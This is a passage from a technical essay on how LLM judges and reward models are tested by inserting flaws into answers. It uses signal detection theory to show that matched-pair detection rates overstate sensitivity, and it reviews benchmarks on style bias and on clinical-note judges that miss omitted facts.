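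That reversal is probably too harsh on side-by-side comparison. The test was run in both orders, and a judge was counted as detecting a flaw only if it chose the original alone. The paper does not define the matching count for harmless edits. If every outcome except a tie in both orders counted as a reaction, a judge that contradicted itself would be scored as missing a flaw but reacting to a harmless edit, which would bring the two figures closer. Wins for the edited copy might also count as reactions, but they wouldn't raise the detection rate. A paraphrase can also change more of an answer than swapping one fruit for another, so some harmless edits may have been easier to see than the flaws. Still, the figures show that the raw 84% can't be used to measure sensitivity to flaws.

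Khan and colleagues' prompts let the judges answer that both versions were equally good, but the judges seldom did. They were therefore not forced to choose, although Khan and colleagues suggest that this is why judges prefer one version. GPT-4-Turbo behaved differently in the 2024 test. With the plain prompts, 74% of the harmless edits left its verdicts unchanged when it compared the answers side by side, and 71% did when it scored them separately. The newer judges find more flaws than GPT-4-Turbo did, perhaps partly because they are more inclined to prefer one version in any pair.

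More detailed instructions made the judges react more often to both flaws and harmless changes. When the prompt listed separate qualities to compare, such as accuracy and completeness, the average side-by-side detection rate for flawed images rose from 67% to 77%, and the reaction rate for harmless changes rose from 72% to 86%. A tester who looked only at the detection rate would choose the more detailed prompt, even though it also increased reactions to harmless changes.

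### When the worse response looks better

A side-by-side view can mislead a judge more when the responses differ in length, tone and detail than when they differ by one edit, as in the pairs so far. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks polished but doesn't. In one pair, the user asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct response describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, drug development and fraud detection, which is more informative but isn't the single example the user wanted.

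They ran the same judges on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, where the better response has no such disguised rival. The figures are the share of pairs in which the judge agreed with the human label:

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, separate | Ordinary pairs, side by side | Misleading pairs, separate | Misleading pairs, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.7% | 88.0% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
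| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 95.8% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Every judge did better side by side on the ordinary pairs and worse on the misleading ones. Coarse scores can't explain much of this. For separate scoring, Jeong and colleagues averaged the grades from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. The resulting scores are nearly continuous, so ties are unlikely. The side-by-side advantage of 4 to 12 points on ordinary pairs is therefore further evidence that the second response gives a judge useful information, beyond the tie-breaking discussed in the previous section.

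When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the misleading pairs side by side, it was right only 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so something about the wrong responses made it prefer them. Better judges showed less of this preference, and for GPT-4o the two methods differed by only 2 points. All of these models are now old, so the results show that the problem exists but not how large it is for current judges.

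When the judge gave an incorrect side-by-side verdict, it had often identified the weakness of the response it chose. The team read 100 explanations for such verdicts, and 64 described that weakness accurately. This matches what Ebadian and colleagues found with planted flaws.

In a further experiment, Jeong and colleagues had the judge assess each response alone in writing, then gave it both assessments and asked it to choose. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. In a control condition, the judge also assessed the responses one after the other but could see both, and accuracy hardly changed (37.6% and 68.7%). So for these two judges, seeing the other response interfered with the assessment itself, and asking for more careful reasoning did not prevent it. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from either method. On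 another set of ordinary pairs, assessing the responses separately lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points, so it kept most of the benefit of comparing.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker responses features that judges tend to like. Side-by-side preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores.

These results are consistent with the studies in which side-by-side viewing helped. Both versions in a matched pair have the same surface features, so those features can't draw the judge to the wrong one. The robot vacuum cleaner response lost to a longer and more varied one, whereas the ibuprofen answer is compared only with another version of itself.

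### Seeing the difference and judging it

A comparison shows the judge where two versions differ, but the judge still has to decide which is better. If one version changes strawberries to raspberries, the judge can notice the difference and check the image to see which fruit is correct. Errors of this kind read well on their own, and in the benchmark by Khan and colleagues, judges missed far fewer of them when they saw both versions.

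Showing both versions helped less when the judge had to work out which one was right. In images, violations of physical law were the hardest flaws to detect, whether the judge saw the versions separately or side by side. One such image shows a bowling ball on a trampoline that stays flat. Next to the original, in which the fabric sags, the difference is obvious, but a judge has to think about the ball's weight to know that the flat trampoline is the mistake. More reasoning did not reliably solve this. In side-by-side comparisons with the most detailed prompt, higher reasoning settings generally made the judges worse, and Khan and colleagues could not determine why.

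A matched pair can also mislead a judge if the flaw looks like an improvement. In one category of the 2024 test, the edited answer makes a new and incorrect assumption about what the user asked for. Out of 81 such pairs, GPT-4-Turbo chose the flawed copy 43 times and the clean answer 4 times. With the prompt that named the quality to judge and added detailed rules, it chose the flawed copy 65 times and the clean answer twice. When it scored the answers separately with the plain prompt, it still did poorly, but it marked down 12 flawed copies. The extra assumption probably makes an answer seem more thorough, especially next to an answer without it, though Doddapaneni and colleagues did not test this. The effect varies between judges. With the same detailed prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the clean answer 25 times and the flawed one 20 times.

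Showing both versions therefore exposes a flaw most reliably when the versions are otherwise the same, the judge can tell which one is right, and it penalizes the difference. Removing the blood-thinner warning meets these conditions if the judge can recognize the drug interaction. The comparison draws attention away from the flaw when the flawed version also has something the judge rewards, such as more detail or a more confident tone. If the editing model also added two friendly sentences about rest and stretching, the same judge might score the flawed copy higher.

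In training, even a side-by-side judge compares independently written answers. An answer that omits a safety warning may also be longer, warmer or better organised than the one that includes it. A high detection rate on matched pairs, where only the warning differs, is therefore weak evidence that the judge would still choose the safer answer.

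## Why is the rate also inflated for models that score each version alone?

A scalar reward model reads one response at a time, so it can't use the clean answer to find the flaw in the copy. But the tester then subtracts one score from the other, which inflates the detection rate by removing the effect of everything the two texts share. If a model deducts 0.3 points for a flaw, and answers to the same prompt typically differ by about a point, it can still score the clean version above its flawed copy 98% of the time. The same flawed copy scores below a different clean answer only 58% of the time.

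### What the subtraction removes

Suppose a complete answer about ibuprofen scores 2.4 and a copy without the blood-thinner warning scores 2.1. A shorter, blunter answer to the same question includes the warning and scores 1.6. The complete answer wins the matched pair by 0.3, but the flawed copy beats the blunter answer by 0.5 in the unmatched comparison, even though the model still deducts 0.3 for the missing warning. This happens because the blunter answer scores 0.8 below the complete one for reasons unrelated to the warning.

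Luggage scales behave the same way. If someone weighs 100 packed suitcases, takes a paperback out of each and weighs them again, all 100 will be lighter. But nobody could weigh a new batch of suitcases once and tell which ones lack a paperback, because suitcases differ by several kilograms for other reasons.

### Deriving the two rates

Call the detection rate on separately scored pairs the matched rate, and the detection rate in unmatched comparisons the unmatched rate. Both depend on the flaw penalty δ, which is the average drop in score when the tester inserts the flaw. The drop varies from case to case, with standard deviation τ. An answer that spends a paragraph on bleeding may lose more than one that mentions it in passing. The unmatched rate also depends on the within-prompt spread σ, the standard deviation of scores across different clean answers to the same prompt. (This σ has nothing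 to do with the function σ in the Bradley-Terry formula.)

Assume that the scores and the drops both follow normal distributions, and that the size of the drop doesn't depend on how high the clean answer scored. Write $C$ for the clean score and $\Delta$ for the drop:

$$C \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2), \qquad \Delta \sim N(\delta, \tau^2), \qquad \text{flawed score} = C - \Delta$$

In a matched pair, the clean version wins if $C > C - \Delta$. The clean score $C$ appears on both sides and cancels, so the clean version wins whenever $\Delta > 0$. Zero lies $\delta/\tau$ standard deviations below the average drop, which gives

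$$\text{matched rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\tau}\right)$$

The function Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. It gives the share of a normal distribution that lies to the left of a given point (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

In an unmatched comparison, the flawed answer meets a different clean answer with its own score $C'$. The clean answer wins if $C' > C - \Delta$, or equivalently if $C' - C + \Delta > 0$. On average the two clean scores are equal, so the average of the left side is δ, the same as before. But $C'$ and $C$ are now scores of different texts, so they no longer cancel. The variances of independent quantities add up, giving $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + \tau^2$, and therefore

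$$\text{unmatched rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}\right)$$

The term $2\sigma^2$ is there because each of the two answers brings its own strengths and weaknesses to the comparison.

Let σ = 1, δ = 0.3 and τ = 0.15. The matched rate is Φ(0.3/0.15) = Φ(2), or about 98%. The unmatched rate is Φ(0.3/√(2 + 0.0225)) ≈ Φ(0.211), or about 58%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. To reach 98% in unmatched comparisons, the penalty would have to be about 2.8 points, more than nine times as large.

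### The same result in terms of correlation

Another way to see the inflation is through the correlation ρ between the clean scores and the flawed scores. For any two quantities, Clark and Hori (1995), in *List length and overlap effects in forced-choice associative recognition*, give the standard rule

$$\text{var}(x-y) = \text{var}(x) + \text{var}(y) - 2\,\text{cov}(x,y)$$

If clean and flawed scores both have variance $\sigma^2$, their covariance is $\rho\sigma^2$ and the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The rate becomes

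$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

The denominator shrinks towards zero as ρ approaches 1, so any positive penalty eventually gives a rate near 100%. With δ = 0.3 and σ = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Share of comparisons the clean version wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 83% |
| 0.98 | 93% |
| 0.99 | 98% |
| 0.999 | over 99.99% |

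The row for ρ = 0 is the unmatched comparison. The worked example corresponds to ρ of about 0.989. (The two versions of the formula differ very slightly, because a drop that varies independently gives the flawed scores a standard deviation of 1.01 instead of 1.)

The penalty is the same in every row; only the copy's resemblance to the original changes. Testers have good reasons to make small edits with few side effects, but such edits tend to push ρ closer to 1. A more careful test can therefore produce a higher detection rate even when the model is no more sensitive to the flaw.

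### Flagging a single answer

The full spread of scores among answers to the same prompt also makes it harder to flag a flawed answer on its own. Suppose a developer flags every answer that scores below some threshold and accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average, so the threshold is $\mu - 1.28$.

Flawed answers average $\mu - 0.3$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.0225} = 1.011$. The threshold is 0.98 points, or 0.97 standard deviations, below that average. The developer therefore catches about 17% of the flawed answers, which is Φ(−0.97), while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones.

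If flaws are rare, most flags are wrong. Out of 1,000 answers of which 5% are flawed:

- There are 50 flawed answers, and the threshold catches about 8 of them.
- There are 950 clean answers, and the threshold wrongly flags 95.
- About 8 of the 103 flags are correct, or 8%.

Flagging answers at random would be right 5% of the time.

Even the 17% is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes a separate threshold for each prompt. If scores varied between prompts as much as GPT-5's did in Landesberg's study, a single threshold for all prompts would catch about 13% of the flawed answers.

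### What changes each rate

The matched rate depends on τ and ignores σ. The unmatched rate depends mostly on σ. Keeping the penalty at 0.3 and varying the other two shows how little one rate says about the other:

| σ | τ | Matched rate | Unmatched rate | Flaws caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | over 99.99% | 58% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 98% | 58% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 84% | 58% | 17% |
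| 1 | 0.60 | 69% | 58% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 98% | 78% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 98% | 66% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 98% | 54% | 13% |

In the first four rows, the matched rate falls from nearly 100% to 69% while the unmatched rate stays at 58%. In the last three rows, the matched rate stays at 98% while the unmatched rate falls from 78% to 54%.

These figures don't depend much on the assumptions. The matched rate is the share of drops above zero whatever shape the distribution has, and assuming normality only provides a formula for it. The unmatched rate in the worked example would stay between 58% and 59% even if the clean score completely determined the drop, whether better answers lost more from the flaw or less. A more serious simplification is that the flawed answer differs from the clean ones only by the flaw and ordinary variation, since real answers that omit a warning may also be worse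 or better in other ways.

### d′ and the √2 rule

Psychologists worked out the same arithmetic for human observers. Signal detection theory dates from the 1950s, and Green and Swets summarised the early work in a 1966 textbook. In the example that Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses, a person on a foggy street tries to tell whether somebody is approaching. The theory treats all the sights and sounds as a single number that is higher on average when somebody is there but varies from one occasion to the next. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation that both cases share:

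$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{signal}} - \mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma}$$

For a reward model, the signal is the flaw and the evidence for it is a low score. If τ is small, d′ is the relative penalty δ/σ, which is 0.3 in the worked example. In Landy's example, some of the variation comes from inside the observer, for instance from random activity in nerve cells. But a scalar model returns the same number each time it reads the same text, so all of its variation comes from differences between texts.

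Single-response flagging corresponds to what psychologists call a yes-no task, in which the observer meets one stimulus and says whether the signal is there. An unmatched comparison corresponds to two-alternative forced choice, where the observer meets two stimuli and picks the one with the signal. Forced choice is easier by a factor of √2 if the noise in the two stimuli is independent. To see why, subtract one measurement from the other. The average difference is +d′ if the signal is in one position and −d′ if it is in the other, so the two cases are 2d′ apart. Subtracting two independent measurements also raises the standard deviation from 1 to √2. Dividing gives

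$$d'_{\text{forced choice}} = \frac{2d'}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,d'$$

The observer's accuracy is then $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, which is the unmatched rate without τ. Landy shows that this accuracy equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms at every threshold.

With d′ = 0.3, the √2 advantage improves accuracy only slightly. If half the answers were flawed, the best threshold would classify 56% of single answers correctly. Choosing between a flawed answer and an unrelated clean one would raise accuracy to 58%.

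Landy also gives a formula for the threshold that minimises errors when signals are rare. If 5% of answers are flawed and both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold for d′ = 0.3 is about ten standard deviations below the average clean score. An evaluator using this threshold would flag practically nothing, even though its matched rate could be 98%.

The factor is far larger than √2 for matched texts because their scores are correlated. With correlation ρ, it becomes $\sqrt{2/(1-\rho)}$, which is √2, or about 1.4, when ρ is zero and about 13 in the worked example. Stanislaw and Todorov's example observer has a d′ of 2, which corresponds to 92% accuracy in ordinary forced choice. A reward model with a d′ of only 0.3 is more accurate than that on matched pairs.

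Clark and Hori imagine the extreme case, a memory test in which the experimenter picks each pair so that the correct item is always exactly one unit more familiar than the wrong one. Because the difference never varies (τ is zero in the notation used here), the observer is always right, even if the familiarity of correct and wrong items overlaps a great deal across the whole test.

Their own experiment shows that people don't always follow this arithmetic. Students learned a list of word pairs and then had to distinguish an original pair from a rearranged one. Several theories of memory predicted that the choice would be easier when the two options shared a word, because their familiarity would then rise and fall together. After a list of 34 pairs, students were right 78% of the time when the options shared a word and 87% when they didn't, the opposite of the prediction. After a list of 100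 pairs, the figures were 71% and 70%. Clark and Hori suggest that students also recalled particular words, and had more chances to do so when the options had no word in common. A scalar model provides no such extra information, because the tester compares only its two scores.

Experiments with pictures fit the prediction better. Rollins, Khuu and Bennett (2024), in *Event-related potentials during encoding coincide with subsequent forced-choice mnemonic discrimination*, showed 43 young adults pictures of objects and later asked them to pick the picture they had seen. Participants did better when the alternative was a near-copy of the correct picture than when it was a near-copy of another picture they had seen. One explanation is that people remember some pictures better than others. This affects a picture and its own near-copy alike, but a near-copy of a different, well-remembered picture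 can seem more familiar than the correct picture.

Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that research on detecting signals confirms the √2 rule, but that the rule sometimes fails when people have to discriminate between stimuli. The rule assumes an ideal observer with independent noise, so testers should check that these assumptions hold before using it to convert one reward-model score into another.

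### The sign of the change and its size

If a tester scores the same matched pair again, a deterministic model gives the same answer. The matched rate is therefore just the share of edits that lower the score. It reports only the sign of each change, so two scorers can have the same matched rate and very different penalties:

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw penalty δ | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Variation in the drop τ | 0.15 | 1.5 |
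| Matched rate | 98% | 98% |
| Unmatched rate | 58% | 93% |
| Flaws caught at a 10% false-alarm rate | 17% | 83% |

Both scorers have a within-prompt spread of 1. Scorer B penalises the flaw ten times as heavily, but its drops also vary ten times as much, so δ/τ is 2 for both.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Scorer A's gap of 0.3 implies only a 57% chance that an annotator would prefer the clean answer, but the matched test counts that gap as a full detection.

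The high rate also depends on how precise the scores are. If Scorer A rounded its scores to whole points, the clean version would win about 30% of matched pairs and tie in nearly all the rest.

A tester can make the detection rate reflect the size of the drop by counting only drops above a minimum. If a detection requires a drop of more than half a point, Scorer A's rate falls from 98% to Φ((0.3 − 0.5)/0.15), or 9%. Scorer B's rate falls only from 98% to 95%.

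*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar tolerance to show that a model can rank responses perfectly and still react to differences that don't matter. There, true quality comes in whole steps, and the score is that quality plus an error that depends on the response. If the error is always smaller than half a step, a better response always outscores a worse one, but equally good responses still get different scores. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, a response that is one step better wins by more than a fifth of a step 98% of the time, and two equally good responses differ by more than a fifth of a step 64% of the time. A drop of that size could reflect a real flaw or nothing important, and counting wins doesn't distinguish the two.

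A deterministic difference in score is real, however small. If the score drops in 98 of 100 matched pairs, the edit almost certainly affects the score, and if harmless edits of the same size don't have that effect, the flaw is the likely cause. The matched test is good at detecting whether a model reacts to a flaw at all, because it can pick up an effect that would take thousands of unmatched comparisons to establish. But the rate doesn't measure how strong the reaction is. Once the score drops in nearly every pair, a penalty ten times larger hardly changes the rate. Whether training can build up the effect of a small penalty over many updates is a separate question, and the answer also depends on the size of the penalty.

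### A test that reports both

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) includes a matched test that gives the average size of the drop as well as its sign. The study trains a small language model to write answers that a stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, will mistake for its own. DeepSeek sees only the task and one answer, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to having written that answer. Each answer is therefore scored alone, as it would be by a scalar reward model, although DeepSeek is a generative judge and judges authorship rather than quality.

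To test whether correctness affected this reward, the researchers took 100 correct answers from each of four task sets and used a fixed rule to make each one wrong. They changed the chosen letter in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and added one to the final number in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They usually flipped an operator, such as plus to minus, in KodCode, which asks for Python programs, and usually changed one part of the query in Spider, which asks for database queries. An automatic checker confirmed that each edited answer was wrong. The researchers also added a harmless label, such as "Candidate response", to the start of both the correct and the wrong versions and scored those too.

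| Tasks | Average drop from the error | Average change from the label, up or down | Correct version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.25 | 0.67 | 91.5% |
| GSM8K | 2.51 | 0.78 | 98.0% |
| KodCode | 2.81 | 0.60 | 95.0% |
| Spider | 4.28 | 0.57 | 100% |

These drops are substantial. The reward is a logarithm, so a drop of 1.25 means the probability fell to about 29% of its earlier value, and a drop of 4.28 means it fell to about 1.4%. The error moved the reward less than twice as much as the harmless label did on CommonsenseQA, but more than seven times as much on Spider. The rates of 91.5% and 100% don't show that difference.

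The rates also put the effects in the wrong order. The average drop was larger on KodCode than on GSM8K, but the correct version won less often there. The formula predicts this if the drops varied more on KodCode. If the drops were roughly normal, τ would be about 1.2 on GSM8K and 1.7 on KodCode.

Some of the edits may also have been easier to notice than ordinary mistakes. On CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, the explanation still supported the original answer, so DeepSeek may have reacted to the contradiction rather than the wrong answer. On Spider, 30 of the 100 edits added an instruction to return no rows, which few people would write by accident.

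The same study has some data on the unmatched case. When the small model gave both right and wrong answers to a question during training, the right ones had the higher average reward on 71% of CommonsenseQA questions, 83% on GSM8K, 78% on KodCode and 90% on Spider. These rates were 10 to 20 percentage points lower than in the matched test, even though averaging over several answers removes some of the noise in a single comparison. The gap isn't a clean measure of the inflation, because of this averaging and because the errors occurred naturally.

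## How much detection survives without the matched clean version?

Detection falls when a flawed response is no longer compared with its own clean copy, but how far it falls varies widely. On one benchmark, a leading reward model of 2024 scored the wrong answer lower in 80% of comparisons when both answers had the same style, but in 34% when the wrong answer was more detailed or better formatted. When judges read clinical notes one at a time, the best method flagged 37% of the notes with a missing fact and 6% of the complete ones.

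### Right and wrong answers in three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, tested nearly 40 reward models on prompts that each have a correct and an incorrect response. Both responses come in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Every correct version meets every incorrect version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt:

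| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Normal accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which both responses have the same style. Hard accuracy covers the comparisons in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style, and easy accuracy covers those in which the correct response does. The reward model scores each response separately, and guessing would give 50% on all three measures.

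A change in style can reverse a correct ranking. In one example, the scalar model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong and lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66. The model therefore passes the matched test by 0.01 points but fails by 0.18 when the wrong answer is longer.

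Only the chat questions have near-matched pairs. GPT-4o answered factual questions, then followed a second prompt, with 23 examples of corrupted sentences, to insert an error into each answer. After people checked that the original was right and the altered copy wrong, 183 prompts remained. (A table in the paper lists 129, but the published percentages fit only 183.) The pairs differ somewhat in length, with the detailed wrong answers averaging about 16% longer than the right ones.

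For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem and kept one right and one wrong. Those answers can differ in method and wording as well as correctness, so even the normal comparisons are unmatched. The safety questions pair a refusal with a response that complies, and the two differ so much that we can learn little from the scores about inserted flaws.

The chat results are therefore the ones to compare with a flaw-insertion test:

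| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard | All nine comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% | 69.5% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 91.1% | 78.5% | 43.9% | 71.2% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2% | 75.4% | 52.1% | 71.2% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 92.4% | 73.4% | 23.7% | 63.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 72.9% | 82.7% | 80.3% | 78.6% |

Skywork and SOLAR are 3 points apart on normal comparisons, where both responses have the same style, and 46 points apart on hard ones. A tester who ran only the normal comparisons would have concluded that the two models are about equally sensitive to factual errors.

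Hard accuracy is a worst case, though, because the style always favours the wrong answer. The last column is a better guide to what happens when style varies without regard to correctness. That variation lowers Skywork's accuracy by about 10 points. That figure still understates the effect of removing the match, because all the versions derive from one original answer, and independently written answers would also differ in content.

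Style can affect the same model more in some domains than in others. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 72% on normal comparisons in both chat and mathematics. On hard comparisons, it fell to 20% in chat but only to 67% in mathematics.

### Scores since 2024

Averaged over the four domains, the best reward model of 2024 scored 70.1% overall and 46.6% on hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer has more detail and formatting than the correct one. Of the 20 best models, 13 scored below 50% on the hard comparisons. The best model's accuracy on them was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so in those domains it usually gave the wrong answer a higher score.

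Two studies from 2026 report the same splits for newer models:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, usual design | 79.1% | 60.2% | 34.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with AdaJudge | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, usual design | 93.1% | 73.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with AdaJudge | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original training data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

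A scalar model usually computes its score from its internal representation of the last token. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) adds layers that refine the representations, then combines the last token's representation with two kinds of average over the text. This improved Qwen3-8B's results on all three splits. With the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, normal accuracy rose by 6 points but hard accuracy fell by 14, so a model can get better at judging same-style pairs while becoming more easily swayed by style.

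Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, changed the training data instead. They estimated how each preference pair affects the model's losses on the easy, normal and hard splits. Then they reweighted the pairs to make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones, and retrained it. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and normal accuracy fell by 1.5. A same-style test would have missed nearly all of this change. The weights came from RM-Bench itself, so the gain is not independent evidence of a better reward model. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points.

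More robust reward models than these are available. Wang and colleagues consider the most robust to be a series of small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers curated 26 million preference pairs.

A judge that sees both responses can also do better overall. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative judge to list the differences between two responses and label each as material or immaterial. The judge then turns the material ones into criteria and picks a winner. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% overall on RM-Bench, with 73.1% in chat, 75.9% in mathematics and 63.2% in code. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 72.5% overall. These percentages average easy, normal and hard comparisons, so they don't show how often an elaborate wrong answer still wins.

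### One good response among several

Best-of-n selection picks the best response only if the reward model scores it above every other candidate. RMB, another reward-model benchmark from 2024, tests this with items that each contain one good response and several worse ones. The model passes an item only if it scores the good response above all the others, so its pass rate can't exceed its pairwise accuracy on the same items.

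In the worked example from the previous section, a clean answer beats one unrelated flawed answer 58% of the time. Against three flawed answers, it comes first about 33% of the time. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so the score is lower mostly because the task is harder. A best-of-n score should never be reported next to a pairwise score without its own chance level.

### Clinical notes read alone

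Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. Clinics and vendors often check the drafts with a language-model judge. The judge reads the transcript and the note and reports problems, with no clean version of the note to compare against.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured which flaws such judges catch. They listed the facts that each transcript establishes, repaired a reference note until it recorded those facts, and then made one change to create the flawed version. Their main evaluation has 495 pairs from 112 consultations. The flawed note omits a fact, such as a clindamycin allergy, in 293 pairs and contains added or altered content in the other 202.

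They varied three features of an ordinary judge: whether it checks only that the transcript supports the note or also looks for anything missing, whether it answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answers once or eight times. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model, with no reasoning before the answer. Four of them show the range. The first two columns of figures are detection rates on separately scored pairs, with ties counted as half:

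| What the judge checks and how it answers | Pairs with added or altered content | Pairs with a missing fact | Notes with a missing fact flagged alone | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, score, once | 91.1% | 54.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 86.9% | 59.1% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

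Telling the judge to look for missing information made it flag more of both the incomplete and the complete notes. None of the eight designs separated the two at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less, the limit Fox and colleagues set for practical use.

The best-scoring design gave an incomplete note a lower score than the complete version of the same note 63.4% of the time. When the complete note could come from any consultation, that rate (the area under the ROC curve) was 57.5%, about 6 points lower. On a separate set of texts in which physicians had labelled incorrect statements, the same design scored 82.7% with matching and 81.1% without it.

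Those gaps are far smaller than the 40 points in the worked example, because this judge gave nearly all complete notes a score of 8 or more, which left little variation for the matching to cancel. It also gave both notes the same score in 41% of the omission pairs. The poor results on omissions therefore come mainly from the judge's low sensitivity to them, which is present even when the tester compares the two scores.

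A judge from the Gemini family, asked to score support and completeness, did better. It caught 19% to 21% of the omissions without the matched clean version, with a false alarm rate of 1% to 4%. It too was much worse at catching omissions than added content.

### Why missing facts are so hard to catch

Like the missing blood-thinner warning, a missing allergy leaves nothing in the text to check. Fox and colleagues connect this to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models saw an original document next to an edited one. Even with the original available, the models were much worse at finding omissions than insertions, which they found well. The proposed cause is that a transformer's attention mechanism needs text to attend to, and an omission leaves none. Adding placeholders where text had been removed recovered much of the lost performance, but a judge can't add them without already knowing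 what is missing.

If this explanation is right, giving the judge a list of facts to look for should help it detect omissions. On a held-out part of the benchmark, a judge that scored the whole note once got 57.0% of the omission pairs right. Adding a list of facts from the transcript to the prompt raised accuracy to 63.4%, and requiring the judge to mark each fact as present or absent raised it to 78.6%. The list alone accounted for about a third of the total gain, and the separate verdicts accounted for the rest. Letting the original judge reason at length, without a list, raised its accuracy from 57.0% to 67.0%.

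Repetition makes omissions even harder to detect. About 32% of the facts in the complete notes appeared in more than one place, so deleting one statement often left another. The best of the eight designs got 69% of pairs right when no trace of the fact remained, but only 53% when a full restatement survived elsewhere. Some of the notes with a restatement are arguably adequate, since a reader can still find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 restatement cases the team built, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the deleted one.

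Applying the same approach to the ibuprofen answer would mean asking whether it mentions blood thinners, but there is no transcript to take that question from.

### Two rules that catch some omissions

Fox and colleagues found two ways to catch omissions in single notes, and both list the facts before checking the note.

The first is a pipeline of separate model calls. One call extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without access to the note. Another removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest. A further check marks each fact as present, partly present or absent, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%.

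The second rule uses one long prompt produced by GEPA, an optimiser that rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The prompt instructs the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. The judge reasons through these steps, then returns a score from 0 to 10. The rule flags a note if it scores below 10 in at least two of three runs. This caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. On the held-out notes, the same prompt without reasoning caught only 10.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%.

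A third method, which also lists facts but has no step to weed out unimportant ones, shows why the matched rate is a poor way to choose between them:

| Method | Pairs with a missing fact | Notes with a missing fact flagged alone | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered list of about 62 facts | 80.9% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline, flagging absent critical facts | 79.5% | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 67.0% | 36.9% | 6.2% |

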